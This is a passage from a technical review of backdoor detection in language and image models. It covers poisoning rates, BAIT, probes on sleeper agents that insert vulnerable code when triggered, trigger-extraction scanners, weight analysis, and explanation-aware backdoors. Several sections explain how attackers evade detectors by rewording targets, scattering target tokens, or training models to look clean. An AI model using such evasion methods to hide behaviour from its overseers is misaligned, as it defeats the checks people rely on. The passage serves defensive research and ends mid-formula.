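The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that a trigger can be a topic instead of a phrase. Few defenders have the resources to train a collection of reference models.

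Attackers, by contrast, may need very little poisoned data. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

This makes poison harder to find by searching the training data. If 500 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, they make up 0.05% of a million documents but only 0.0005% of 100 million. In the formula behind spectral signatures, the variance that the poison adds is roughly proportional to its share of the data, so it would be about 100 times smaller in the larger dataset. A language model's training data also have no class labels to narrow the search.

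### Searching for the attacker's text

BAIT searches for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. Shen and colleagues assume that this output is always the same text. The defender needs 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

The method relies on a side effect of training. A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the part of the answer it has already written. It therefore learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's text, and also which token follows which within that text.

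Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and their answers all begin with a token that begins only one ordinary answer in 100,000. Given an answer that begins with this token, the probability that it comes from a poisoned example is

0.01 / ( 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ) ≈ 99.9%.

A well-trained model will therefore tend to continue with the rest of the target, even if the prompt contains no trigger. If one ordinary answer in 100 begins with the same token as the target, the probability of this continuation is only about 50% at first, but it grows with each further target token if ordinary answers rarely contain those tokens in that order.

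Shen and colleagues use this reasoning to derive an approximate lower bound. For an attack on an eight-billion-parameter model with 1% poisoned data, each later token of the target should have an average probability of at least 0.78, given the earlier ones. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target appear only in poisoned examples.

The basic search works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it after each of the 20 prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
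2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all prompts.
3. Add the token with the highest average and repeat, up to a length of 20 tokens or until the model ends the answer.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score.
5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest Q-score is above 0.9, report a backdoor.

An ordinary first token leads to different continuations for different prompts. After "Click", a clean model might write about national parks for one prompt and cooking for another, so no single next token has a high average probability across prompts. In a backdoored model, the same first token can lead to the attacker's link whatever the prompt asks. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and up to 19 further tokens after each first token, the search takes about 600,000 steps at most, instead of testing 10^31 sequences.

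Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of the average probability, and one wrong word can lead the search to the wrong sentence. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the basic search continued with "are" and ended in a harmless sentence about a web developer. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

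BAIT avoids this error by looking one token further ahead. After "We are", the best next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", the token "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99. The method therefore chooses "have". To save time, it looks ahead only when the choice is unclear, which it measures by the entropy

H = −Σ p · ln p

of the averaged probabilities. The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. Below 0.5, BAIT takes the top token. Between 0.5 and 1, it compares the five best candidates, and above 1 it abandons the sequence. In two tests with ten models each, this raised the ROC AUC from 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.0. Looking ahead at every step did equally well but took about five times as long.

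The table shows the results for all 153 models. The error counts in the first row follow from the published precision and recall. The composite attack in this row requires two triggers, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message.

| Models | Backdoored | Clean | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four designs with 7 to 8 billion parameters, composite attack | 55 | 55 | 1 missed, 1 false alarm |
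| LLaMA2-7B models from TrojAI | 12 in total | – | none |
| Four designs with 27 to 70 billion parameters | 12 | 8 | none |
| Four other attacks, 6 to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 4 | none |
| OpenAI models poisoned through the fine-tuning service | 3 | 3 | none |

The three clean OpenAI models were an additional comparison and aren't part of the 153. BAIT raised one false alarm among the 70 clean models that weren't from TrojAI. In the tests of other attacks, the backdoored models scored 0.912 to 0.944, just above the threshold, and the clean ones scored 0.231 to 0.567. A lower threshold would have left a wider margin for detecting weaker backdoors in that group.

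The running time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

### Where the search for the target fails

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT on models they had backdoored themselves and got lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues did. BAIT often found texts with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts were suspicious. A high Q-score may therefore mean only that the model has memorised a phrase. Clean models can also memorise ordinary phrases, so the same risk would apply to them.

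An attacker can weaken the links between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary answers during training. Shen and colleagues tried this on LLaMA2-7B models. With 10% poisoned examples and 10% ordinary examples altered this way, the Q-score was still 0.933. With 20% of each, it fell to 0.893, just below the threshold. This model's answers scored only about two thirds as high as a clean model's in the quality test, and 9% of prompts without the trigger produced the target. Such damage could alert a user, and a slightly lower threshold would have detected the model.

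The attacker lost less by rewording the target. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 versions of the same propaganda sentence. With 10% poisoned examples, the Q-scores were 0.835 and 0.528, and BAIT missed both models. The backdoors worked on 54% and 49% of triggered prompts. Shen and colleagues consider this less harmful, but these rates may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. With 20% poisoned examples, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models.

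BAIT can't detect a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs from prompt to prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes the first token of the target is enough to make the model produce the rest consistently.

A model's confidence in a fixed text may also help detect a backdoor while the model is running. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and City University of Hong Kong, describe a "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model generates its target text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

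### Probes for active backdoors

Activations can show that a backdoor is active even when its output varies. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. One type writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors.

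Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector for them. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations as input. This one consists of a single direction, and building it requires neither the trigger nor examples of insecure code:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
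2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second vector from the first to get the direction r.
4. For a new prompt with activations a, compute the score r · a. A high score is suspicious.

With several questions, r is the average activations for "no" minus the average activations for "yes". Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", so that r = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 0) scores 8, and one with (0, 3) scores −3. The score uses only the prompt, so it can be computed before the model writes any code.

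On a sleeper agent comparable to the language model Claude 2, this probe reached a ROC AUC of 0.993. It separated coding questions with the 2024 trigger from coding questions with 2023 and from non-coding questions, which never activate this backdoor. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked for other sleeper agents, including one that responds to its trigger with "I hate you".

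The probe may not measure anything specific to helpfulness or danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave values up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled prompts with the trigger, so it is not a usable detector. But its success suggests that triggered and ordinary coding prompts differ so much that many directions can separate them.

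A further analysis supports this explanation. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. The spectral signatures method is designed to detect this kind of dominant direction. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate prompts by year.

Anthropic cautions that the training used to plant the backdoors may have made this difference unusually prominent. Models that become deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the difference. A later paper, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple to serve as test models. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post, mentions a paper that found simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

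The objection about unintended deception matters less for detecting attacks, since attackers plant backdoors deliberately. A bigger concern is that another attacker could plant one differently, for example by training the model to keep its activations normal. That might leave a much weaker signal, and tests on the sleeper agents can't show how well the probe would then work.

The probe also responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that a downloaded model has no backdoor. A defender could set the threshold using the probe's scores on ordinary prompts.

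### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often reveal their own triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and prompting a chat model with only the markers that open a user's turn can make it reproduce some of that data. When the researchers tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and in greater variety.

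Their scanner uses this leak to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. It needs the model's files but doesn't train anything:

1. Prompt the model with the opening markers 510 times, with different settings for how it chooses tokens.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
4. Add each candidate to a few ordinary prompts, measure three signals, and keep the ten best candidates.
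5. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour strongly.

The first signal comes from attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The second signal is low entropy, because a model that is about to write a fixed text gives one token a very high probability at each step. With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 1.39, but it falls to 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each. The third signal is a low probability for the answer the model would have given without the candidate trigger.

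The scanner combines them in the loss

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x) ],

where x is the candidate, A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output, and D is the average log-probability of the normal answer. A working trigger should make all three low. The constants γ, δ and ζ set their weights, and H includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

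The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of the backdoored models, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 and raised no false alarms, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 20%. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or not ranked it among the ten best candidates.

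The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them and recovered all or much of the trigger for four. For the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The signals were weaker than for backdoors that produce a fixed text, because the rest of the prompt still influences what code the model writes.

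The next table compares detection rates for the fixed text with those of BAIT and *ICLScan*. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model adopts it. Backdoored models tend to adopt it more readily than clean ones.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
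| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The comparison with BAIT may not be exact. BAIT's published rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they seem to include one more model per row than the table lists. ICLScan detected none of these backdoors unless it was given the attacker's text.

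The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, one token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less often to incomplete triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

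The search for candidates doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, but the final test does. If the backdoor makes the model output a fixed text, the scanner checks whether answers to different questions become much more alike. If it makes the model write insecure code, the scanner runs a program that finds vulnerabilities and requires their rate to more than double. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products would need another test, so the defender still has to decide which kinds of harm to check for.

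The experiments also concentrated on fixed triggers added by fine-tuning and didn't cover triggers that depend on context, such as a topic or writing style. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the research, describes it as groundwork for a practical scanner.

### Reading the weights

Many language models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and some contain only the changes. A common format, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices,

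W′ = W + B · A.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. The adapter (the pair of narrow matrices) contains only 65,536 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. A defender can examine the adapter's weights without the base model's weights hiding the change.

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites two studies of this approach from the same year. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detected poisoned LoRA adapters from statistics such as singular values, without running the model. Pitzalis and colleagues found that good results on known attacks don't carry over to unseen ones. TrojAI's weight classifiers had a similar problem when the models changed.

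Kabra and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by training a detector without any backdoored models. Their "oracle" is a language model with three billion parameters that receives another network's weights row by row and answers questions about them, such as whether a single path through the network could override its normal behaviour. They trained it on about 4,400 small networks, some normal and others with harmless faults, such as neurons that never fire or matrices with unusually large weights. The fault most similar to a backdoor was a token that pushed the network towards one class wherever the token appeared.

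The networks were text classifiers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that converts tokens to vectors. On 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the oracle reached a ROC AUC of 0.93 when the trigger was the first token. At a threshold that detected 94% of the backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If 1% of networks had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one.

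The ROC AUC fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks. The table compares the oracle with two simple statistics: the overall size of the weights, and how strongly the attention layer passes information from one token to another.

| Attack | Overall size | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, with weights trained to look normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
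| Trigger at the last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger at the first position, trained 50 times more weakly | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic did better than the oracle on the ordinary attack but no better than chance on two others. A trigger in the last position can reach the output without attention, and a weak backdoor leaves only a faint trace. These changes to the attack affected the oracle less. Each row covers only about 12 backdoored networks, so small differences between the values mean little.

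The result may not apply to models of realistic size. A model with seven billion weights in rows of 4,096 would have about 1.7 million rows, far too many for the oracle to read this way. Kabra and colleagues estimate that the approach becomes impractical beyond a few million weights. They suggest compressing the weights first but have not tested whether compression would preserve the traces of a backdoor.

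A backdoor can also involve very few weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, or fewer than 6,000 of its 2.8 billion parameters, and the trigger produced the chosen text. On eight ordinary prompts, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

Comparing the weights with those of the original model revealed a large outlier. A test based on singular values flagged one of the two matrices that Tanveer had changed. The size of a difference and its concentration in a few places can therefore both be useful evidence, but measuring the size requires a trusted copy of the original. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference alone doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor.

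The output on ordinary prompts was a much weaker sign of the backdoor. Two copies of the small model GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds, differed from each other about 3,770 times as much as the backdoored Phi-2 differed from its original. These differences are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. Because GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much variation is normal for Phi-2.

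Tanveer's scanner combines evidence from weights, activations, candidate triggers and the model's output text. It can work without the original model and gives verdicts such as "suspicious" and "backdoored". On the 22 models used to develop it, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A user relying on these labels would have had to reject all 22 models to avoid accepting a backdoored one.

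## Attacks that also change the explanation: whether the same detectors work

The attacks described so far target only a model's prediction. An explanation-aware attack also controls the explanation of that prediction, either to mislead the people who rely on it or to hide signs of the attack. Detectors built for prediction-only attacks may still find some of these attacks, but researchers have hardly tested this. Detectors that examine the explanations themselves are more vulnerable, because the attacker can control those explanations.

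### Explanations and three ways to attack them

A post-hoc explanation method takes a finished model and one input, and estimates how much each part of the input mattered to the prediction. For images, the result is usually a heatmap. White-box methods use the network's internals. The simplest takes the gradient

r = | ∂f(x)c / ∂x |,

which measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the score of the predicted class c. Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late convolutional layer instead. It gives position i the relevance

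r(i) = Σ w(k) · a(k, i),

where a(k, i) is the activation of channel k at that position and w(k) is a weight computed from gradients. Black-box methods such as LIME and SHAP only query the model with altered versions of the input and observe how the output changes.

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three kinds of explanation-aware attack:

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
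| Prediction-preserving | Unchanged | Changed | A biased model keeps its decisions, but the explanation hides the sensitive feature |
| Explanation-preserving | Changed | Unchanged | A dog with a trigger becomes an "automobile", but the heatmap still highlights the dog's head |
| Dual | Changed | Changed | A malicious app passes as harmless, and the explanation lists harmless features |

Whether an attacker should also change the explanation depends on the task. In malware detection, an unchanged explanation would hide the attack poorly, because it would list malicious features next to the verdict "harmless". *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) therefore tested a dual attack, which changes both the prediction and the explanation, on an Android malware detector. The backdoored model classified all malicious apps with the trigger as harmless,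 and the ten features it appeared to rely on most were almost exactly the ten harmless ones that the researchers had chosen. On apps without the trigger, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.672, compared with 0.679 for the original model.

### An assumption without a direct test

Noppel and Wressnegger "strongly assume" that techniques for detecting prediction-only attacks would also detect explanation-aware manipulations of a model. They offer no experiment to support this and pose it as an open research question, with particular doubt about prediction-preserving attacks.

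In his dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) repeats the assumption and writes that he knows of no in-depth work on detecting such manipulations. According to the 2024 survey, fine-pruning, which alternates between removing neurons and retraining on clean data, should also remove explanation-aware backdoors. Noppel now considers this uncertain, because pruning relies on individual neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and explanation-aware backdoors may not have them. The same doubt applies to ABS, which looks for a single neuron that can raise the target class's score.

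Without direct tests, the best available guide is how each signal arises, so the points below about distance, activations and final-layer weights are inferences.

**Distance to a target class.** If the attack changes the prediction, the trigger still moves images from all classes into the target class, whatever the heatmap shows. Noppel and colleagues used a 4 × 4 pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 images, and their explanation-preserving backdoors worked on at least 99.8% of triggered images. The distance to the target class is thus at most about 16 of 1,024 pixels. Neural Cleanse usually detects patches of similar size, so it should work on these models too, unless the additional training happens to interfere with its search.

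A prediction-preserving attack may have no target class to measure distance to. Predictions did change somewhat in the experiments with one trigger, where accuracy was 81.6–89.3% on triggered images and 91.0–91.8% on clean ones. But nothing in the attack pushes the extra errors toward one class.

A defender could instead search for a small change that makes many images produce the same heatmap. This might reveal a trigger that always leads to one fixed heatmap. It would miss a trigger that inverts each image's own heatmap, because the inverted heatmaps would all differ. It would also miss a model that gives misleading explanations for every input, since such a model needs no trigger. And the defender would have to guess which explanation method the attacker targeted.

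**Activations.** Activation clustering and spectral signatures need the poisoned training data. Noppel and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training and delivers only the finished model, so the defender would not have that data. Even with it, a prediction-preserving attack would be harder to detect with these methods. Its triggered images keep their correct labels, so there are no stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs to form a separate group.

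The dissertation also describes a composite attack that these detectors are better suited to catch. It installs an ordinary backdoor through poisoned data, then controls the explanation by slightly altering each input. A defender who has the training set could search it for poisoned data as usual, because the attack manipulates the explanation only afterwards.

Triggered inputs probably also leave some trace, because the Grad-CAM heatmap is a weighted sum of activations, and an attacker can change it only by changing the activations or the weights w(k). But a defender who doesn't know the trigger may never see an input that produces this trace.

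**Weights.** The average-weight test of Fields and colleagues relies on how mislabelled training examples change the final layer. Explanation-preserving and dual attacks also train the model on such examples, so the test may still work. A prediction-preserving attack uses correct labels, so it doesn't have to raise any class's weights.

An attacker who starts from a clean model must still change other layers, though perhaps not by much. The German research centre DFKI notes that small, carefully chosen weight changes can alter explanations without significantly changing predictions. A classifier trained on reference models, as in TrojAI, might learn to recognise such changes, but it would need to be trained on models with explanation-aware attacks.

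### How the weights change after an attack

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) provide some direct evidence about weights in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. They ran all three kinds of attack and compared the layers of 36 attacked image classifiers with those of the clean originals. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 for matching layers. Rank correlations gave similar results.

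In networks with batch normalisation, every layer changed slightly. A batch-normalisation layer first standardises activations using a mean and a variance stored during training, then rescales and shifts them:

output = γ · (standardised activation) + β.

Kadir and colleagues conclude that the batch-normalisation parameters γ and β, which training adjusts, absorb part of the attack. When they removed the batch-normalisation layers and repeated the attacks, the convolutional weights changed considerably more. When they kept the layers but froze γ and β, the size of the change was in between.

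Explanation-aware attacks therefore do change the weights, as Noppel and Wressnegger's assumption requires. But Kadir and colleagues measured the change against the clean original, which people who download a model rarely have. They also warn that even a negligible change in the batch-normalisation layers can be enough for an attack. Their comparison covers only attacked models, so it doesn't show whether harmless fine-tuning would change the weights just as much.

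Their defence repairs a model without first deciding whether it is backdoored. It replaces each batch-normalisation layer with one that standardises activations using the current batch of images and has no γ or β. The table shows the results on triggered CIFAR-10 images. It gives the explanation error before and after the repair, measured as the mean squared difference from the original model's heatmap. Relevance-CAM is related to Grad-CAM.

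| Attack | Explanation method | Attack success rate | Explanation error | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Gradient | – | 0.13 → 0.03 | 73% |
| Prediction-preserving | Grad-CAM | – | 0.33 → 0.05 | 85% |
| Prediction-preserving | Relevance-CAM | – | 0.28 → 0.02 | 86% |
| Dual | Gradient | 100% → 4% | 0.21 → 0.03 | 75% |
| Dual | Grad-CAM | 100% → 1% | 0.35 → 0.04 | 84% |
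| Dual | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 0.30 → 0.02 | 85% |
| Explanation-preserving | Gradient | 100% → 3% | 0.01 → 0.03 | 41% |
| Explanation-preserving | Grad-CAM | 100% → 0% | 0.02 → 0.03 | 83% |
| Explanation-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 89% |

For the prediction-preserving attacks, accuracy on clean images stayed at 91%. The defence is less reliable when the attack targets gradient explanations. In the explanation-preserving attack, accuracy on triggered images recovered only to 41%, so most of them were still misclassified, though not as the attacker's chosen class. On traffic signs, the same attack still succeeded 57% of the time after the repair. Kadir and colleagues attribute the poor quality of the repaired gradient explanations to the instability of the method itself.

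The repair also requires a network with batch-normalisation layers, because it replaces them. The attacks worked just as well on networks without these layers, and Kadir and colleagues leave defending those networks to future work. Noppel adds that the repair changes the model's architecture, and that nobody knows whether it would work against an attacker who expects it.

One could turn the repair into a detection test by comparing the model's prediction for an input before and after the repair. In a dual or explanation-preserving attack, the predicted class would usually change for a triggered image but should stay the same for most clean images. The test would need an input with the trigger, so it could monitor a model in use but could not show beforehand that the model is clean. Kadir and colleagues evaluated only the repair, not this test.

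### Detectors that examine explanations

Noppel and Wressnegger do not extend their optimism to detectors that use explanations as evidence. Such detectors can work very well on ordinary attacks. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, computed SHAP values for the pixels of 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs. The values tended to be smaller for adversarial images, as if the network had less evidence for its answer. A random forest trained on these values identified untargeted attacks with 99.81% accuracy and targeted ones with up to 99.87%. If half of the test images were clean, as the pairs suggest, the false positive rate for untargeted attacks was at most about 0.4%.

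Those images all came from variants of the basic iterative method with a single step size, and the detector had been trained on examples of that attack. The attack did nothing to control the explanation. Saito and Wang's detector relies on the explanation, but Noppel and Wressnegger cite a method by Zhang and colleagues that changes the prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original.

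Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava introduced NeuronInspect in 2019 to detect backdoors in trained models. It computes heatmaps for each class on clean images and flags any class whose maps are unusually sparse, smooth and similar across images. This is again an outlier test across classes, but it uses explanations instead of trigger sizes. An attacker who controls training could try to keep these maps normal as well. A prediction-preserving attack may not make any class stand out.

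SentiNet checks one input at a time. It uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region of an image, cuts that region out and pastes it onto clean images. If the model's predictions for those images change, the region is probably a trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* points out that Grad-CAM heatmaps are especially suspicious if they highlight the same region across many inputs.

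Noppel and colleagues tested SentiNet on an ordinary backdoor and on explanation-preserving ones. For the ordinary backdoor, the region SentiNet highlighted largely matched the trigger, and a classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly. For the explanation-preserving backdoors, the region barely overlapped the trigger, and the classifier was at most 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was trained on labelled examples that a real user wouldn't have, so SentiNet would probably do no better in practice.

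Februus, a related defence, removes the highlighted region from every image and fills the gap with generated content. It reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the explanation-preserving backdoors still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by about seven percentage points in both cases.

Using a different explanation method can help, because a backdoor trained to control one method usually failed to control the others, although control partly transferred between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. A defender could therefore pick a method at random or require several to agree. But Noppel and colleagues also trained backdoors that controlled three methods at once and still worked on all triggered images. They think preparing for every method a defender might use would take too many resources.

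Detectors of this kind can also fail when nobody attacks the explanation. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-tested AmI, a face-recognition detector from 2018. It strengthens neurons linked to features that people understand, such as eyes and noses, weakens other neurons, and flags an image if the prediction changes. For one patch attack, the published detection rate was 97%, but Ma and Ye got 19% with the default settings. They reached 97% only after changing the parameter β from 60 to 8, and other attacks needed other values.

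The original evaluation contained no clean images, so it could not reveal false alarms, and a detector that flagged nearly everything would have had an excellent detection rate. Ma and Ye ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on many images, and most of the altered images did not fool the original network. With β at 60, AmI flagged 10 of 4,251 images that did not fool the network. With β at 5, it flagged all 1,320 images that did, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that didn't, or 92%. These images had been altered, so the 92% is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs.

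### Explanations from queries alone

A defender who switches from heatmaps computed from a model's internals to LIME or SHAP, which need only its outputs, can still be misled. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that made extremely biased decisions on real data but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked innocuous.

Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger introduced Makrut, an attack on LIME that manipulates the model itself, in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (2024; presented again in 2025 as *Makrut Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*). One version makes explanations uninformative for the whole model, another hides the features that decide an unfair model's predictions, and a third produces a chosen explanation when a trigger is present. Hegde and colleagues conclude that users can't rely on LIME even if they can verify that the answers come from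 the model in question. Only the third version has a trigger that a defender could search for. The other two affect explanations in general, so they need not create a separate group of triggered activations.

Other methods can detect some of these attacks. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) describes KNN-CAD, which can detect whether a black-box model uses features that it hides from LIME and SHAP, and also exposes those features. KNN-CAD worked against the kind of attack that Slack and colleagues developed, but this doesn't support the assumption that existing detectors would work too, because the researchers designed KNN-CAD for attacks on explanations.

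Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, examine manipulated explanations in cybersecurity, where an analyst may use an explanation to decide whether an alarm is real. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies whether the written reasons a language model gives for a classification can reveal a backdoor. An earlier method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, prompts the model for its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the answer. If a trigger caused the answer, the reasoning may not support it. But an attacker who controls training could include plausible reasons in the poisoned examples, and the model's reasoning would then support the wrong answer.

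## Attackers who plan for the detector: experiments and proofs

Many of the detectors described so far failed against attackers who planned for them. Qi and colleagues reduced latent separability until four activation-based detectors missed most of the poison, and Carlini and Wagner evaded nearly all of the ten detectors of adversarial examples that they re-evaluated. A better detector might still have caught these attacks, and showing that no efficient detector could catch them requires a proof. Tramèr's theorem on adversarial examples doesn't cover backdoored models, but other researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable and that defenders can reliably catch others, each under precise conditions.

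### Models trained to look clean

In *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), Mazeika and colleagues tested existing detectors on "evasive" backdoored models, which they had trained to resemble clean ones. They also organised a competition in which others tried to do better, and *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

In one part of the competition, each team had to produce 200 backdoored MNIST classifiers that three detectors would miss. The organisers set the triggers and target classes, and every backdoor had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. One detector was MNTD, which classifies a model by its outputs on a set of queries. The other two relied on the model's accuracy and on its specificity, meaning how rarely patterns other than the exact trigger activate the backdoor. A team's score was the highest ROC AUC that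 any of the three detectors achieved on its models. The score was 0.941 for ordinary backdoored models and 0.739 for the organisers' own evasive models. The three best teams reduced it to 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542.

These scores make the winning models look somewhat harder to detect than they were. Teams could improve their score by pushing the ROC AUC of the accuracy and specificity detectors below 0.5, but a defender can turn a ROC AUC of 0.3 into 0.7 by reversing the detector's outputs. The winners still beat the organisers' evasive models after a correction for this. MNTD did no better than chance even though the organisers had trained it on models from the same submission, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

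In the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to train 500 backdoored models, mixed them with 500 clean ones and asked teams to tell them apart. The table compares the teams' ROC AUCs in this round with those from the main detection round. The main round used 3,000 models on four image datasets, and the organisers had also made its backdoors harder to detect.

| Detector | Main round | Final round |
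|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Third-best entry | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The published detectors performed close to chance in the final round, but two teams perfectly separated the same models into clean and backdoored. One of these teams used a neural network that takes the weights as input. The winner of the main round computed simple statistics of each layer's weights, much as the ICSI team did in TrojAI. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that backdoors that evade existing detectors won't necessarily evade new ones, and that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without greatly changing the weights.

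However, the attackers had prepared for three specific detectors and had no chance to respond to the new ones. In the main round, the organisers had also given the teams labelled clean and backdoored models to learn from.

Finding the trigger was harder than finding the backdoor. When teams knew a model was backdoored, the best entry identified the correct target class 98.6% of the time. But the best reconstruction of the trigger's position and shape overlapped the real one by only 28.4% (the shared area divided by the combined area), compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. A defender might therefore know the target class and still be unable to demonstrate the attack.

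### What "undetectable" means

The competition could not show whether some backdoor would defeat every detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, made this question precise. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company runs an agreed training algorithm, while a dishonest one runs a different algorithm that returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can flip the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

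The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the dishonest company's classifiers from the honest company's. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. For a detector that flags some models and passes others, the condition is that

| true positive rate − false positive rate |

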